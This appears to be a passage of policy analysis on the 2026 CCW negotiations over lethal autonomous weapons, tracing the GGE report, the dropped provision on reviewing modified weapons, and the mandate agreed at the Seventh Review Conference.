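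The paragraph helps a delegation that wants to reopen the definition, because nobody can answer that the matter is closed. One state could ask to add a new kind of weapon, and another could ask to exempt the missile defences on its warships. But the paragraph does not assign anyone to monitor the technology, and it sets no date for a review. Suppose that by 2029 armies are linking drones from several manufacturers so that one finds a target and another attacks it, and governments disagree about whether the linked drones are a single system. Any party could propose a clarification under I.1.C, and any other party could block it. The parties could have changed the characterization by consensus without the paragraph, so its main use was probably to reassure governments that were nervous about accepting a definition.

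Under paragraph IV.2, states should review any modification that significantly changes an existing weapon system's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. A defence ministry that installs new targeting software would not have to wait for a meeting. It would check the software against IHL before relying on it, possibly years before diplomats at a conference noticed the change.

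This is still a national weapons review, though, and each state would decide what counts as significant. An air force that updates a drone's recognition software every month could call each update minor, even if the drone chose quite different targets in December than in January. IV.2 also would not apply if the weapon stayed the same but the battlefield changed, for example because the enemy had started using decoys that the testers had never seen. A separate paragraph, III.7.C, covers changes that a weapon makes to itself. Under it, states are asked to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during an operation.

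The text also encourages states to exchange their practices on weapons reviews voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. France and Germany had wanted their committee of technical experts to host such exchanges, but the rolling text provides no forum for them. In such a forum, states might have developed a shared understanding of what counts as a significant modification, which IV.2 depends on but does not define.

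### What survived in September 2026

In den Bosch had decided early on to keep the question of a permanent body out of the group's report. According to the United Nations transcript of the March session, he did not plan to recommend arrangements for after the mandate ended, because he thought the Review Conference should settle those. At the same session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks.

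On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records his reasons for the deletions. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons because delegations could not agree on how binding its wording should be. He had also removed a reference to technology from what was apparently the paragraph on IHL applying regardless of the technology used, because some rules concern only particular weapons.

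The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September and kept the characterization with changes. Before the adoption, the chair put his reading of the characterization on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he based it on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system falls outside the characterization if the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the time and the specific target or group of targets. A column of vehicles that an officer has picked out would count as such a group. An order to attack any tank in a certain valley would not specify such a group, because the system would decide which objects to attack.

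The characterization also seems to have remained open to revision. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye cited paragraph 25C as leaving it without prejudice to future understandings. Türkiye did not mention modification or the exclusion of certain systems, so its statement does not show whether all of the December wording survived.

The group dropped the provision on modified weapons. Four days later the states met in a Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the automatic transcript of that session, France listed several missing elements, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on systems changing their own mission parameters, and details on testing. Ireland regretted the removal of reviews after modification, which were still in the chair's text of 5 June. The ordinary weapons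 review remained, but Türkiye specified that each state would conduct it according to its own obligations.

The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. That can only be part of the explanation, because the December text describes its contents, including IV.2, as wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. Nine months later, delegations were giving up wording they already had. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But the December consensus applied only if states agreed on everything, and a government might have accepted IV.2 in return for something it did not get.

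The loss matters more because the characterization depends on what a weapon can do. Suppose an army buys an attack drone whose operator must confirm every target, and the manufacturer later issues an update that makes confirmation optional. The drone can now attack without an operator and falls within the characterization, although its hardware is unchanged. A careful government would review it again under its existing duties. If a government did not, other governments would have no agreed text to cite, judging by what France and Ireland found missing from the September report.

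Brazil noted that the report also no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. The ICRC thought it mostly restated general principles of IHL without turning them into operational guidance. Such general wording will become outdated slowly, but it leaves states more to work out for each new weapon.

### Exchanges, subgroups or negotiations

At the Preparatory Committee, the United States made the most detailed proposal for keeping up with technology. It wanted a mandate of several years and suggested subgroups on specific legal or technical issues, since writing an instrument would require more detailed work than before. It also said the group would have to stay current with rapid changes in technology and state practice. It therefore proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their IHL obligations when they use autonomous weapons, to inform the drafting and build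 confidence.

A technical subgroup would resemble the Franco-German committee, but it would belong to the GGE. If it were open to every party, it would avoid the objection that Cuba and Brazil had raised to the committee, though the United States did not specify who could join. It would presumably end when the mandate did. The exchanges would cover practice more than technology. A government might explain how it trains operators to question a machine's choice of target, and others would learn about the machine only indirectly. Türkiye had already stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

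India also argued that rules should keep pace with the technology. It wanted the group to have enough time for further deliberation and to be a forum where states could discuss how they were applying the agreed elements and the eleven guiding principles at home. This differs somewhat from the American idea of exchanges to help with drafting, which would lose their purpose once the draft was finished. Because governments keep applying a text after it is drafted, a forum on implementation could become a lasting review, although India proposed it only as part of the group's next mandate.

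Many other delegations thought more discussion was the wrong response. Austria said another deliberative mandate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Brazil called a simple continuation unacceptable, and Ireland and New Zealand took much the same view. Mexico shared India's premise that technology moves quickly but drew the opposite conclusion, that states should start negotiating. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days at most if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

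Singapore offered the best case for waiting. It argued that a binding treaty would be premature and hardly effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out, and it was open to a mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work. That work would help if those states were holding back because of unanswered technical questions, but Russia's statement suggests that Russia, at least, was not. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, a position that a better understanding of how drones learn would not change much.

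Technical work and negotiation are also compatible. Norway wanted a negotiating mandate and proposed adding meetings of specialists, as the parties had done when negotiating on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. France listed technical questions that needed deeper expert discussion and was still willing to negotiate an instrument. The American subgroups could have worked with or without a negotiating mandate. The states disagreed about the purpose of the work, above all whether it should end in a treaty.

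Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had submitted a paper on the options to the same meeting, and New Zealand said it covered a wide range. Brazil said one option was to continue the existing deliberative mandate. Panama pointed to a paragraph on using Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call for a conference. No delegation that discussed the paper said it included a technical body. In their statements that day, France and Germany did not mention the committee they had proposed in 2017 and 2021.

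### Competing mandates

In October the supporters of negotiations proposed two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, then proposed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5 to call for negotiations in the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

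The United States responded with a working paper dated 4 November. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, describes the working paper and the conference's decision in detail.

| Proposal or decision | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
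| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that the pace of technology was a reason not to adopt a treaty. It said states could revise a non-binding instrument more easily as weapons and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

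The point about revision is partly right, since changing a non-binding text would not leave states bound by different versions, as amending the protocol on mines did. But CCW states would still need consensus to change it, and they have done little to revise the non-binding text they already had. There were eleven guiding principles in 2019 and still eleven in September 2026, although India regarded the new elements as building on them. The Convention's voluntary guidelines on improvised explosive devices do change, probably in part because the secretariat has the task of updating them. The American plan for a "first version" implies later ones, but the proposal as 日本時事新聞 summarises it does not assign anyone to prepare them.

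Norway and Switzerland had been open to a compromise in September. Both wanted a legally binding instrument but were willing to combine it with other commitments or guidelines. This would let states revise advice on testing without renegotiating the prohibitions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but they did not get a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording through the final night. A proposed "framework protocol" became a protocol, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", roughly the combination that Norway and Switzerland had been open to. At about 2 a.m.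 the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone.

The parties gave the GGE two more years to develop an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The 2023 mandate had asked only for elements. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether IHL needs further development and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the September elements as the starting point.

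The account of the decision in 日本時事新聞 mentions no technical committee, subgroup or regular exchange. The parties did add one permanent post to the Convention's small secretariat, but this was to handle a larger workload. If the group wants technical advice, it will probably have to fit it into its ten meeting days a year, which in 2027 fall in early March and from late August to early September. The group could discuss the American and Indian ideas then if no delegation objected, along with the question of when a modified weapon needs a new review, which both France and the United States wanted to pursue.

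The conference also failed to carry out its formal review of how the Convention and its protocols were working, because the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons, but the dispute over observers had been building for some time. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the transcript of the Preparatory Committee's opening on 7 September, records Russia's position that non-governmental organisations have no automatic right to speak in plenary meetings. Russia accepted the existing rules for that meeting only and wanted the issue settled before November. The issue was still unresolved when the conference began, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

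Russia accepted the rules in September because it regarded the meeting as technical. It thought outside organisations could contribute expertise to such meetings if they kept to their subject and accused no state. Independent specialists might therefore find it easier to speak at a technical review than at a Review Conference, although an engineer who reported that a particular country's drone had failed its tests could be seen as accusing that country.

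The next Review Conference is due in 2031, ten years after the sixth. The GGE's recommendation in 2028 will affect how states could update whatever they agree. A protocol would need a formal amendment, while a non-binding instrument could be changed at an ordinary annual meeting if no state objected.
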